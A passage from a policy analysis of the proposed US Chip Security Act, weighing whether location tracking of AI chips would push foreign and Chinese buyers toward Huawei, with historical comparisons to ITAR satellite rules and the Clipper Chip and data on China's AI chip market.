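A location check can't turn a chip off, but buyers may fear that a later law will require chips that Washington can disable. They have some reason to, because Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, originally wanted to go further than tracking. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes his plan for a law that would both track chips and stop them from booting up without a proper export licence, though he acknowledged that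 the second part would be technically harder.

The Chip Security Act as introduced that month left out the duty to block unlicensed chips, but it would require officials to study related ideas. The text published by the House Select Committee on China lists "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law interpreted the second as a kill switch.

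By June 2026 the drafters had removed both items from the list. The U.S. House of Representatives' wording requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. Commerce's proposed regulations must also explain how the rules would work in countries with data localization or privacy laws, which partly addresses TechNet's complaint.

Foster has not given up on operating licences. After the Nvidia smuggling scandal in November 2026, he said he would introduce a stricter proposal the following year. According to Infobae, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

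The think tank RAND had already proposed a design for such licences in January 2024, according to the Center. Each licence would let a chip do a limited amount of processing, and the user would have to renew it periodically. The issuer could then stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending the chip a command and even if the chip was offline.

This gives the critics a reasonable argument about timing. A company that builds a data centre in 2028 expects to use its chips for several years, so it has to consider what American law might require in 2031 as well as what it requires now. An export ban threatens the company's next order, but an operating licence requirement could also stop it from using chips it has already bought. A buyer who would accept location pings might still pay something to avoid that risk.

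Supporters reply that people should judge the Act by what it requires. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that a chip with ping software would keep working normally even if a smuggler moved it to another country. The group also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this is too strong. The Act would not direct Commerce to require them, but it would not rule them out either. Foster's licence proposal would need a new law, and one congressman's announcement is weak evidence that Congress will pass it, though it may be enough to worry a cautious foreign buyer.

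### How foreign sales could help Huawei at home

If customers in third countries turned to Huawei, the extra sales could help pay for the chips it sells in China, because designing a processor and writing its software cost about the same whether Huawei sells a hundred thousand or a million. Foreign developers would also find faults and adapt their programs to Huawei's hardware, which would make it more useful to Chinese companies. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall that overseas sales likewise help American companies finance research and the next generation of products. But while Huawei's output is limited, each processor it sells to the Gulf is one fewer for Chinese companies, so foreign sales could slow China's shift to its own chips at first and speed it up only once production had grown.

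### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

Tiahrt bases his warning on a law he voted for in 1998. In 1996, a Chinese rocket had failed while carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems Loral. An insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover more launches, and American engineers joined the committee that reviewed the failure, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020). The Space Review reports that a congressional inquiry found such reviews had passed technical information to China without the legally required State Department licences.

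Congress responded in that year's defence authorization act, the same kind of law that now includes the Chip Security Act. The 1990s act moved commercial satellites and their components from the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses to the State Department's munitions list. From March 1999, they fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover missiles and fighter jets.

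The rules also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites. A European manufacturer that used such a part needed American permission to export the satellite, and could not send it to China for launch. Satellite Today (2000) reported that European companies were increasingly looking for suppliers inside the European Union. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning it contained no American parts covered by the rules. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

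The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell over the same years, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a 2007 government study cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). The study concluded that ITAR had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries. In the survey for the 2014 assessment, 257 organizations said that American export controls had led foreign organizations to avoid American parts or design their products without them.

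Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. The highest comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group whose figure Breaking Defense cites.

| Estimate | Period | Total loss | Approximate loss per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government study, 2007 | 2003–06 | $2.35 billion | $588 million | Bureau of Industry and Security; Hoffner |
| Government survey, 2014 | 2009–12 | $988 million to $2 billion | $250 million to $500 million | Hoffner |
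| Estimate drawing on talks with satellite executives, 2006 | Since 1999 | $2.5 billion to $6 billion | $360 million to $860 million | The Space Review |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | About $2 billion | Breaking Defense |

Both government figures come from companies' own reports of lost business, and many of those companies wanted looser rules. But even the 2007 estimate equalled about 17% of American space companies' foreign sales at the time, so the losses mattered if the companies were roughly right.

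The size of ITAR's contribution to the fall in market share is less certain. In 2001 the State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner also cites the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

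He also finds that launches of ITAR-free satellites can explain very little of the decline that the government measured over 2002–05. The first one was launched in April 2005, and statistics record a satellite's revenue in its launch year, usually at least three years after the order. Customers may still have moved to other European models because of ITAR. But the American share later recovered, which studies that end in 2008 miss. By 2013 it had reached 69%, higher than before the 1998 law, although ITAR still applied.

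The ITAR-free label turned out to be partly false. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product line by 2013. American investigators found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" model had contained American parts, because some suppliers had neglected to get licences. The episode weakens the case made by critics of chip tracking, because even an advanced European company found it hard to do without American parts, but it also supports them by showing that a seller can attract customers by promising freedom from American rules, whether or not the promise is true.

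By May 2011 the State and Defense departments had concluded that the US could conditionally remove commercial satellites from the munitions list without threatening national security (Satellite Today, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011), but the change took effect only in November 2014. Tiahrt blames the delay on Congress having written the controls into law, so officials couldn't relax them on their own. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce waive its requirements, but only under strict conditions.

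The main weakness of the comparison is that satellite customers had other suppliers. Alcatel already built satellites that could compete with American ones, and mainly needed to replace some components. In September 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind its American rivals in quality and scale, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China lacks the capacity to meet world demand. A Malaysian cloud company that dislikes tracking may therefore have to wait a long time for an alternative to a tracked Nvidia chip.

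The two policies also burden buyers in different ways. ITAR licensing delayed satellites, and the rules kept those with American parts off Chinese rockets, which is why Hoffner considers China the main market for ITAR-free models. Customers had practical reasons to avoid American parts even if they trusted them. A location check adds some paperwork to a lawful sale but does not prevent it. The satellite case is therefore good evidence that buyers will pay to avoid American restrictions, but much weaker evidence that they will abandon American suppliers over suspicion alone.

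### The Clipper Chip and encryption exports

The Clipper Chip is a closer match for the distrust argument, because its opponents objected to hidden access. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would keep copies. The chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field with every encrypted call, which officials who had obtained the key could use to decrypt the call.

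Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The government assured the public that the chip was secure, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge its access field, keep the strong encryption and lock the government out. The Center describes this flaw as a way for outsiders to get in through the backdoor, which is almost the opposite of what Blaze found. The equivalent danger for location verification is that a smuggler could fake a chip's location, which would make tracking less useful but would not expose an honest customer's data.

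Only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper Chip, according to the Center, and political support for it collapsed. Washington also limited exports of strong encryption during the 1990s. Foreign companies not bound by those limits sold a growing range of encryption products, and American software makers complained that their own government was driving customers to foreign competitors.

Export limits on encryption were more like ITAR than like tracking, because they stopped American companies from selling the product customers wanted. Encryption was also unusually easy to replace, since a small team of good programmers anywhere could write a strong program and copy it at almost no cost. Replacing an Nvidia processor requires advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on.

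The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons why location checks differ from the Clipper Chip itself:

- **No new hardware.** The Clipper Chip put special decryption keys into physical devices, whereas a software update could add ping-based verification to existing AI chips.
- **No access to data.** The government designed the Clipper Chip so that it could read private communications. Ping software would estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles and could not see what the chip was computing.
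- **An open process that companies run.** The Clipper Chip used secret algorithms from a classified programme. Under the Act, companies would do the checking and notify officials only when they found evidence of diversion.

The most important difference between tracking chips and listening to phone calls is that a ping doesn't require the chip to reveal a customer's model or files. Company control is a weaker distinction, because Commerce could still keep its own register of exported chips and require companies to supply the information for it. Such a register would be far less intrusive than listening to phone calls, but a foreign government could reasonably object to it.

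If a software update can make an existing chip report its location, some owners of chips already in China, lawfully or not, may also distrust every future update. They could refuse updates and keep their chips offline, but they would lose software improvements and repairs. So although updates make tracking easy to add, they also give these owners a small extra reason to prefer a Chinese chip next time.

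### What distrust can still change in China

For now, any distrust that a tracking rule creates could hardly reduce lawful sales of American AI chips to China, because Chinese buyers are purchasing almost none. Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia still sold less advanced chips in the region, but most were presumably for uses that the Act does not cover, such as gaming computers.

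The argument would be stronger again if Washington reopened the market. Suppose that in 2029 it licensed 100,000 advanced processors for sale to China on condition that they carried location checks. If Chinese companies bought only 70,000 because they feared remote control, and replaced the other 30,000 with Huawei chips, tracking would have caused that substitution, since the export ban would not have blocked those sales. Critics could then cite the lost sales as a real harm of tracking, provided that Washington would have licensed the chips without it.

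Expectations could affect chip choices before then. A Chinese cloud company deciding which chips to write its software for has to consider whether it can rely on American hardware in five years. Washington has already restricted the H20 and then licensed the more powerful H200, so the company has good reason for doubt even without a tracking rule. A tracking mandate, and talk of operating licences to follow, would give it another reason to doubt that even chips it had lawfully bought would keep working.

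American companies lawfully sell far more chips in other countries than in China, so distrust could affect more sales there. Washington does now require a licence to ship advanced chips to some of those countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Losing sales there would hurt American companies, whoever gained them. The lost sales would speed up China's shift to its own chips only if the customers bought Chinese chips, rather than buying from another American supplier or not buying at all, and if Huawei could fill their orders without diverting chips from buyers in China.

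## The case that tracking reduces the pressure

Many supporters of the Chip Security Act disagree with the chip industry and think tracking will help American companies sell more chips abroad, because Washington can license sales more freely when it knows where the chips end up. If American officials can't distinguish an honest cloud company in Malaysia from a smuggler's front company, they may restrict sales to both, which gives the honest company a reason to consider Huawei. If the honest company could show that its chips were still in Malaysia, officials could pursue only the smuggler and let the honest company keep buying from Nvidia.

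The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents chip tracking as a way out of a dilemma for BIS. The bureau can now either impose broad restrictions, which hinder smuggling but increase demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more diversion. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, called the Act essential if the United States is to spread its AI technology aggressively around the world without helping its adversaries. The bill's lead sponsors made much the same argument in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that new ways to prevent diversion would "open new markets" for American companies (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

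O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more cautious. They think governments might need extremely high confidence in verification before rolling back existing export controls, and would probably still want other safeguards. But they think verification could feasibly make Washington less likely to extend the controls to more countries. Their example assumes that officials could also deactivate chips found in a forbidden country, a capability the Chip Security Act would not require. It would make verification more persuasive to Washington, but also less acceptable to foreign buyers if the critics are right about their fears.

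### The companies behind the June 2026 letter

On 18 June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act, in a letter reported by NBC News. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, the companies said the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the same NBC report, adds that they expected better verification to bring higher sales, faster export approvals, access to new markets and larger supply contracts.

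The signatories included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. According to Sputnik, all three develop location-tracking technology, and they acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit from the bill. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all six companies as technology-tracking firms. This makes "US industry" in the title misleading, as the chipmakers' association opposed the bill. GeoComply had already published a paper with the American Security Fund in February 2026, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology*, urging Congress to pass the bill.

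A tracking mandate would bring these companies customers even if it led to no extra export licences. Their support shows that they expect a market for tracking, but it is weak evidence that chip sales will grow. Only BIS can speed up approvals, and the signatories can't promise that it will.

### The argument step by step

The supporters' conclusion depends on five claims:

1. American officials often can't tell which foreign buyers are diverting chips.
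2. When they can't tell, they restrict whole countries.
3. Some of the restricted buyers turn to Chinese chips.
4. Location verification would show reliably enough which buyers are honest.
5. Officials who had that information would restrict fewer buyers.

All five are empirical, but the last also involves a value judgement, because officials must decide how much diversion to risk for more sales. The argument also assumes that buyers will accept tracked chips. The trade group ITI (2025) disputed this in a letter that asked Congress to support a study of location verification instead.

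There is good evidence that officials lack information. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said the smuggling his bureau catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. There is also good evidence that diversion leads to restrictions on whole countries. In March 2026, after a smuggling scandal involving the server maker Super Micro, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Secretary to consider suspending all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips to China or to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). In November, BIS imposed new licence requirements on three of those four countries.

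The claim that restricted buyers turn to Chinese chips is weaker, and the Action Fund's own figures count against it. The group says Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was about 1.8 million. At that rate, Huawei could meet only a ninth of that demand and would have few chips to spare for Malaysia. Broad restrictions might make foreign buyers want Huawei chips that they couldn't get.

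The basic technology for verification exists, but whether it would work well enough depends on what officials want from it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a working ping system for Nvidia's H100 that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, though they put nothing in writing.

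Reliability is a harder problem. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. They recommend a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Leads help investigators catch smugglers, but to license sales more freely, officials would also need confidence that buyers who pass the checks are honest.

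CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that a missing reply can be hard to interpret because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres stay off the internet for security. If 400 of a buyer's 10,000 chips don't respond, someone would have to check in person whether they are spares in a storeroom or have been smuggled to China.

The cost of the ping system would not prevent the bargain. CSIS puts the software update at less than $1 million and a worldwide network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, a year of running the servers would cost as much as 50 to 350 chips. Audits and compliance staff would add to the cost, but a modest increase in licensed sales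 could pay for a lot of verification.

### Whether tracking replaces other restrictions

The claim that officials would impose fewer restrictions once they had tracking is the least certain. In late 2026, tracking advanced alongside new restrictions. BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November, and two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would make foreign neoclouds use its location software. In the same announcement, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, Nvidia said it was confident that Congress would set appropriate limits on which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. Days later, the Chip Security Act cleared its last obstacle to joining the defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts.

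Many of the Act's supporters want this combination. American Compass published a letter asking Congress to pass all three measures. Eastland reports that Warren, who backs all three, summed them up as sending China no chips and no equipment to make them, and tagging every chip that leaves the United States. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) says the Act "doesn't diminish the need" for strong export controls. FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, supports the Act and cites a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

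Legislators who see tracking as a way to enforce a ban have little reason to loosen the ban once tracking works. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more export licences because of the Act, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tracking led to wider exports.

But the companion bills are a poor test of that argument. They mainly restrict the sale of chips and chipmaking tools to China itself, and tracking was never likely to replace those restrictions. The November rule is a better test because it affects third countries. Part of it addresses remote access, which location verification can't detect, so even perfect tracking would leave Washington with a reason to regulate who rents the chips.

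BIS justified the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries by the risk of diversion, so tracking could, in principle, have made it unnecessary for buyers who verified their chips. Nvidia had introduced its location software almost a year earlier, so BIS could have offered those buyers an exemption. Instead it exempted recipients headquartered in the United States, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian company that could account for every chip would still need a licence.

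Malaysia's promise of more information did not exempt it from the rule either. The week before, its trade minister had said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. But BIS had probably almost finished the rule by then, so this is weak evidence of how BIS would respond to a disclosure system that was already working.

Supporters can reasonably reply that no tracking mandate was in force in November 2026, and that Washington restricted whole countries, as they would expect without one. The Act would not bind exporters until about the end of 2027, so nobody has yet seen how officials behave with reliable location data.

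An earlier sign may come from the November rule. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If BIS revised the rule to exempt foreign buyers who verify their chips' locations, that would be strong evidence for the supporters' view. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries, as A&O Shearman notes, and adding them after Nvidia's tracking had spread would count against it.

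### Where assurances have eased restrictions

Washington has sometimes granted easier access to chips in return for assurances about how buyers will handle them. The November rule, for example, exempts transactions in the United Arab Emirates that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. But Washington's wider relations with the Emirates may matter as much as any check on the chips.

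BIS had offered a broader version of this bargain through its Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let approved data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The November rule abolished the programme. This counts against the supporters' prediction, because the programme had given foreign data centres a formal way to get chips in return for accepting scrutiny.

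Sales to China are another example. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. Among other conditions, recipients must screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States. But the Trump administration had already decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and there is little sign that these conditions persuaded it to do so.

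Washington has also dropped a much broader restriction without requiring tracking. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Pressure from companies and allied governments may therefore do more to widen exports than better information about where chips are.

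CSIS proposes an explicit exchange in which buyers would verify their chips voluntarily and Washington would reward them with streamlined access. The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act went less far. CSIS says it let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies complied. Under a mandate, every exporter has to verify, so a company gains nothing by volunteering unless Commerce chooses to reward good results.

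### Third countries and China

Even if tracking keeps Malaysia buying from Nvidia, it may do nothing to slow the replacement of American chips inside China. Supporters' claims are mostly about other countries. The Action Fund wants those countries to choose American chips over Chinese ones, but it also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. A location check would not help a Chinese company that wants a Blackwell, because it would only confirm that the chip was in China, where the law forbids it.

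Tracking could ease the pressure inside China if Washington allowed more sales there on condition that the chips stayed with approved users. But a ping with a typical error of 50 or 60 miles can't show whether a chip has moved from an online retailer to a military institute across Beijing. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to visit the site and check. The AI Overwatch Act could also make it harder for future administrations to loosen limits on sales to China, according to The Standard. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Washington might have less need to keep chips out of rival countries if it could monitor what the chips were computing, but that would take a more intrusive technology than location verification.

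Tracking that worked well enough to persuade Washington to license more chips would probably also reduce smuggling, which would increase the pressure on Chinese companies that rely on smuggled chips. The net effect depends on how many more chips Washington licensed. Suppose it licenses 100,000 a year to Southeast Asia and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 10,000. If tracking cuts the diverted share to 4% and Washington responds by licensing 200,000, smugglers get 8,000. If the share falls only to 6%, they get 12,000. In that case Chinese buyers would have less reason to switch to Huawei, but only because more American chips were being smuggled into China, which is the outcome the supporters want to prevent.

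Keeping foreign customers with Nvidia could even increase the use of Chinese chips in China at first. If Huawei makes 200,000 chips a year and broad restrictions lead foreign companies to buy 20,000 of them, 180,000 remain for Chinese buyers. If tracking lets those foreign companies stay with Nvidia, Huawei can sell all 200,000 at home. Over several years, the lost foreign sales could slow Huawei's progress and leave fewer good Chinese chips, but Chinese companies would still be unable to buy the best American ones.

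## How much the earlier export controls had already moved Chinese buyers

A tracking mandate can turn Chinese buyers away only from American chips they would otherwise have bought, and by 2026 many of those purchases had already stopped. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. These figures come from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters saw, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

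### Market shares from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. IDC put its share at 55% for 2025. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI chips in China that year, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, 1.65 million from Chinese makers and about 160,000 from the American company AMD, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

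IDC's report on the first half of 2026 also gives growth rates, so shipments can be estimated for each half of 2025. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 44% fewer than a year earlier, it shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. The same calculation gives about 1.9 million for the whole market. Subtracting these numbers from the annual totals gives shipments for the second half.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers | Basis |
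|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 95% | Not given | 5% at most | Nvidia's claim, in Tom's Hardware |
| First half of 2025 | About 64% | About 16% | 36% at most | Calculated from IDC's growth rates |
| Second half of 2025 | About 47% | About 24% | 53% at most | Calculated from IDC's totals |
| All of 2025 | 55% | About 20% | 41% | IDC, in Khaleej Times |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | 47% to 66% | IDC, in The Standard |

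The last row gives a range because the five Chinese makers with published shares total 47%, and smaller Chinese companies and AMD split the remaining 19% in unknown proportions. The half-yearly figures for 2025 are also approximate, because IDC may have revised its counts between the two reports.

Nvidia's share fell by about 31 percentage points in the two and a half years after October 2022, or roughly 12 points a year, and then by 30 points in a single year. The most likely reason for the slow start is that buyers could still get the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China. The shift sped up after Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025.

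The series has no figure between the 95% and the first half of 2025, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall came from the rules of October 2022 and how much from those of October 2023. The 95% is also Nvidia's own figure and may describe revenue, while IDC counts chips. Nvidia's processors cost more than most Chinese ones, so its share of units in 2022 may have been lower than 95%, and the early decline smaller than the table suggests.

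Export controls don't fully explain the latest part of the decline either. Washington began to allow sales of the H200 in December 2025, yet Nvidia's shipments fell from about 990,000 in the second half of 2025 to 678,000 in the next six months. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments as stalled in "regulatory limbo", and Beijing was requiring Chinese companies to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

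The shift towards Chinese chips may not continue at the same pace. Shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia makes, fell 26% in the first half of 2026, but IDC expects a fall of only 9% for the whole year. That implies growth in the second half, although Chinese GPU makers could get some of it.

### Why market shares can mislead

Domestic chipmakers' share of a country's market rises when imports fall, even if they make no more chips. If China bought 60 American and 40 Chinese chips one year, then 20 American and 40 Chinese chips the next, the Chinese share would rise from 40% to 67%.

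By IDC's figures, the share of all makers other than Nvidia rose from about 36% in the first half of 2025 to 66% in the first half of 2026. The fall in Nvidia's shipments alone would have lifted that share to about 51%, and the growth in the other makers' shipments alone would have lifted it to about 52%. Falling imports of Nvidia chips could therefore account for roughly half the rise.

The other half reflects real growth. Makers other than Nvidia shipped about 640,000 more chips than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Revenue has grown too. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that Moore Threads, a smaller GPU maker, took in 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Huawei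 expected its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

But export controls probably did not cause all of the growth in domestic sales. In 2025, Beijing began a new round of spending on AI infrastructure, and many of the local computing centres it financed had implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times. Some of those centres would presumably have bought Huawei chips whatever American policy was.

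Counting chips also ignores differences in their speed. About 70% of the growth came from accelerators other than GPUs, which include chips for running already trained models. Shipments of these accelerators rose by nearly 80%, or about 450,000, to just over a million. If each Nvidia chip did the work of two Huawei chips, for instance, Nvidia would have supplied more than twice as much computing power as Huawei in the first half of 2026, despite shipping only 19% more chips.

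Even the number of Nvidia chips is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, and its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026. Both are hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included smuggled Blackwell processors. Smuggling at the rate the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated for 2024 would supply about 70,000 chips every six months, only a tenth of IDC's figure. Most of the rest were presumably weaker chips that Nvidia could sell legally, or stock it had delivered to distributors earlier.

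A tracking mandate would have little effect on sales of weaker processors that it doesn't cover. IDC's total is therefore an upper limit on the purchases that tracking could still displace, and the real number is probably well below it.

Sources also conflict over Huawei. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, four times the annual output the Action Fund gives. Huawei may have sold from stock, or the two sources may be counting different things. But the gap weakens any argument that depends on Huawei having almost nothing to sell.

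### What Chinese developers still prefer

Many Chinese buyers appear to have changed suppliers without changing their minds about which chips are better. CEIAS found that developers still choose Nvidia for training, largely because of its software. IDC attributes the fall in GPU shipments to the limited supply of chips eligible for sale in mainland China, rather than to a loss of customer interest.

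Some Chinese customers were willing to break the law and pay four or five times the price of a Huawei chip to get an American one. Smuggled American chips cost roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each in 2024, by the Action Fund's estimates. Huawei's reported revenue for 2025 works out at about $9,200 for each chip that IDC counted, or less if some of the money came from complete servers. The smuggled chips cost more partly because they were more powerful and partly because smugglers charged for their risk.

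Government actions also suggest that Chinese buyers prefer foreign chips. If buyers already favoured domestic hardware, local authorities would have little need to tell computing centres to buy Chinese chips, and Beijing would have little need to make companies ask permission before importing Nvidia chips.

However, the preference has weakened. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei based its 2026 revenue forecast on orders already received from private companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Much of the demand was for Huawei's 950PR chip, which had only just entered mass production. IDC also says that competition is shifting from the speed of a single chip to how well thousands of chips work together. That should help a company with slower chips, provided it can link them efficiently.

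If buyers still prefer Nvidia, suspicion of a location check will change their orders only if it outweighs that preference. A mandate that stops smuggled chips from arriving affects buyers whatever they prefer, because they can no longer choose those chips.

### How restricted companies changed suppliers

Researchers can use company records to separate the effect of a control from China's general growth by comparing companies affected by the control with similar ones that weren't. Most such studies examine the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that American exporters may supply only with a licence. The first Trump administration expanded chip controls mostly by adding companies such as Huawei to the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. A listing is far harsher than a location check, so its effects are better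 read as an upper limit on the effects of tracking than as a forecast of them.

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), compared Chinese companies on the Entity List or two related lists with Chinese companies that Washington had not listed, or not yet. It used a database of supplier-customer relationships that ran to the autumn of 2023. All the companies had bought from American suppliers beforehand, and the comparison covered three years before and after each listing.

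Converted into percentages, their results show that listed companies ended 70% to 76% more relationships with American suppliers than the comparison group did. They also formed 49% to 60% more relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%. This is good evidence that losing American suppliers led companies to find Chinese ones within a few years.

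The evidence about Chinese companies, though, includes only 211 yearly observations of listed companies, against about 271,000 of the others. The comparison accounts for a company's number of customers but not its industry, so it may match some chipmakers with makers of unrelated goods. The two groups did follow similar trends before the listings. But the database counts relationships, so a company that replaced an excellent American component with a mediocre Chinese one would look as successful as one that found an equally good replacement.

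Companies may also respond to export controls by shrinking. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study by researchers at the American non-profit MITRE, used financial records of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. Companies listed under the controls lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets compared with unlisted ones. Their solvency did not change significantly, so on average the listings did not bankrupt them.

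These losses suggest that Chinese suppliers could not fully replace American ones. But the losses may overstate the damage, because the records don't show whether a listed company moved business to a new affiliate that the US government had not yet listed. If it did, the revenue would disappear from the listed company's accounts even though the same people kept doing the same work.

Chinese suppliers can gain when the US restricts exports to their Chinese customers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports that Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48% more than expected after Washington added their customers to an export restriction list, while American suppliers' shares did 2.93% worse than expected. Investors evidently expected some business to move to China, but share prices only reflect expectations, and the orders may never come.

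### Whether the controls led to more Chinese research

Designing a better chip takes years of research, much longer than the months it can take to replace a supplier. The largest estimates of an effect on research come from a much older control. In 2007, BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods that could have military uses. It had first proposed to cover 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used that decision as a natural experiment. They studied about 10,400 Chinese importers, comparing those that had bought goods on the final list with those that had bought only the goods BIS dropped.

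After 2007, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Most of the response came from private companies.

Chinese suppliers of the goods controlled by the 2007 rule filed 361% more patents in related technologies, but this was an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier per year, from about 0.02. These suppliers had to be identified from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, so some may have entered the business because of it.

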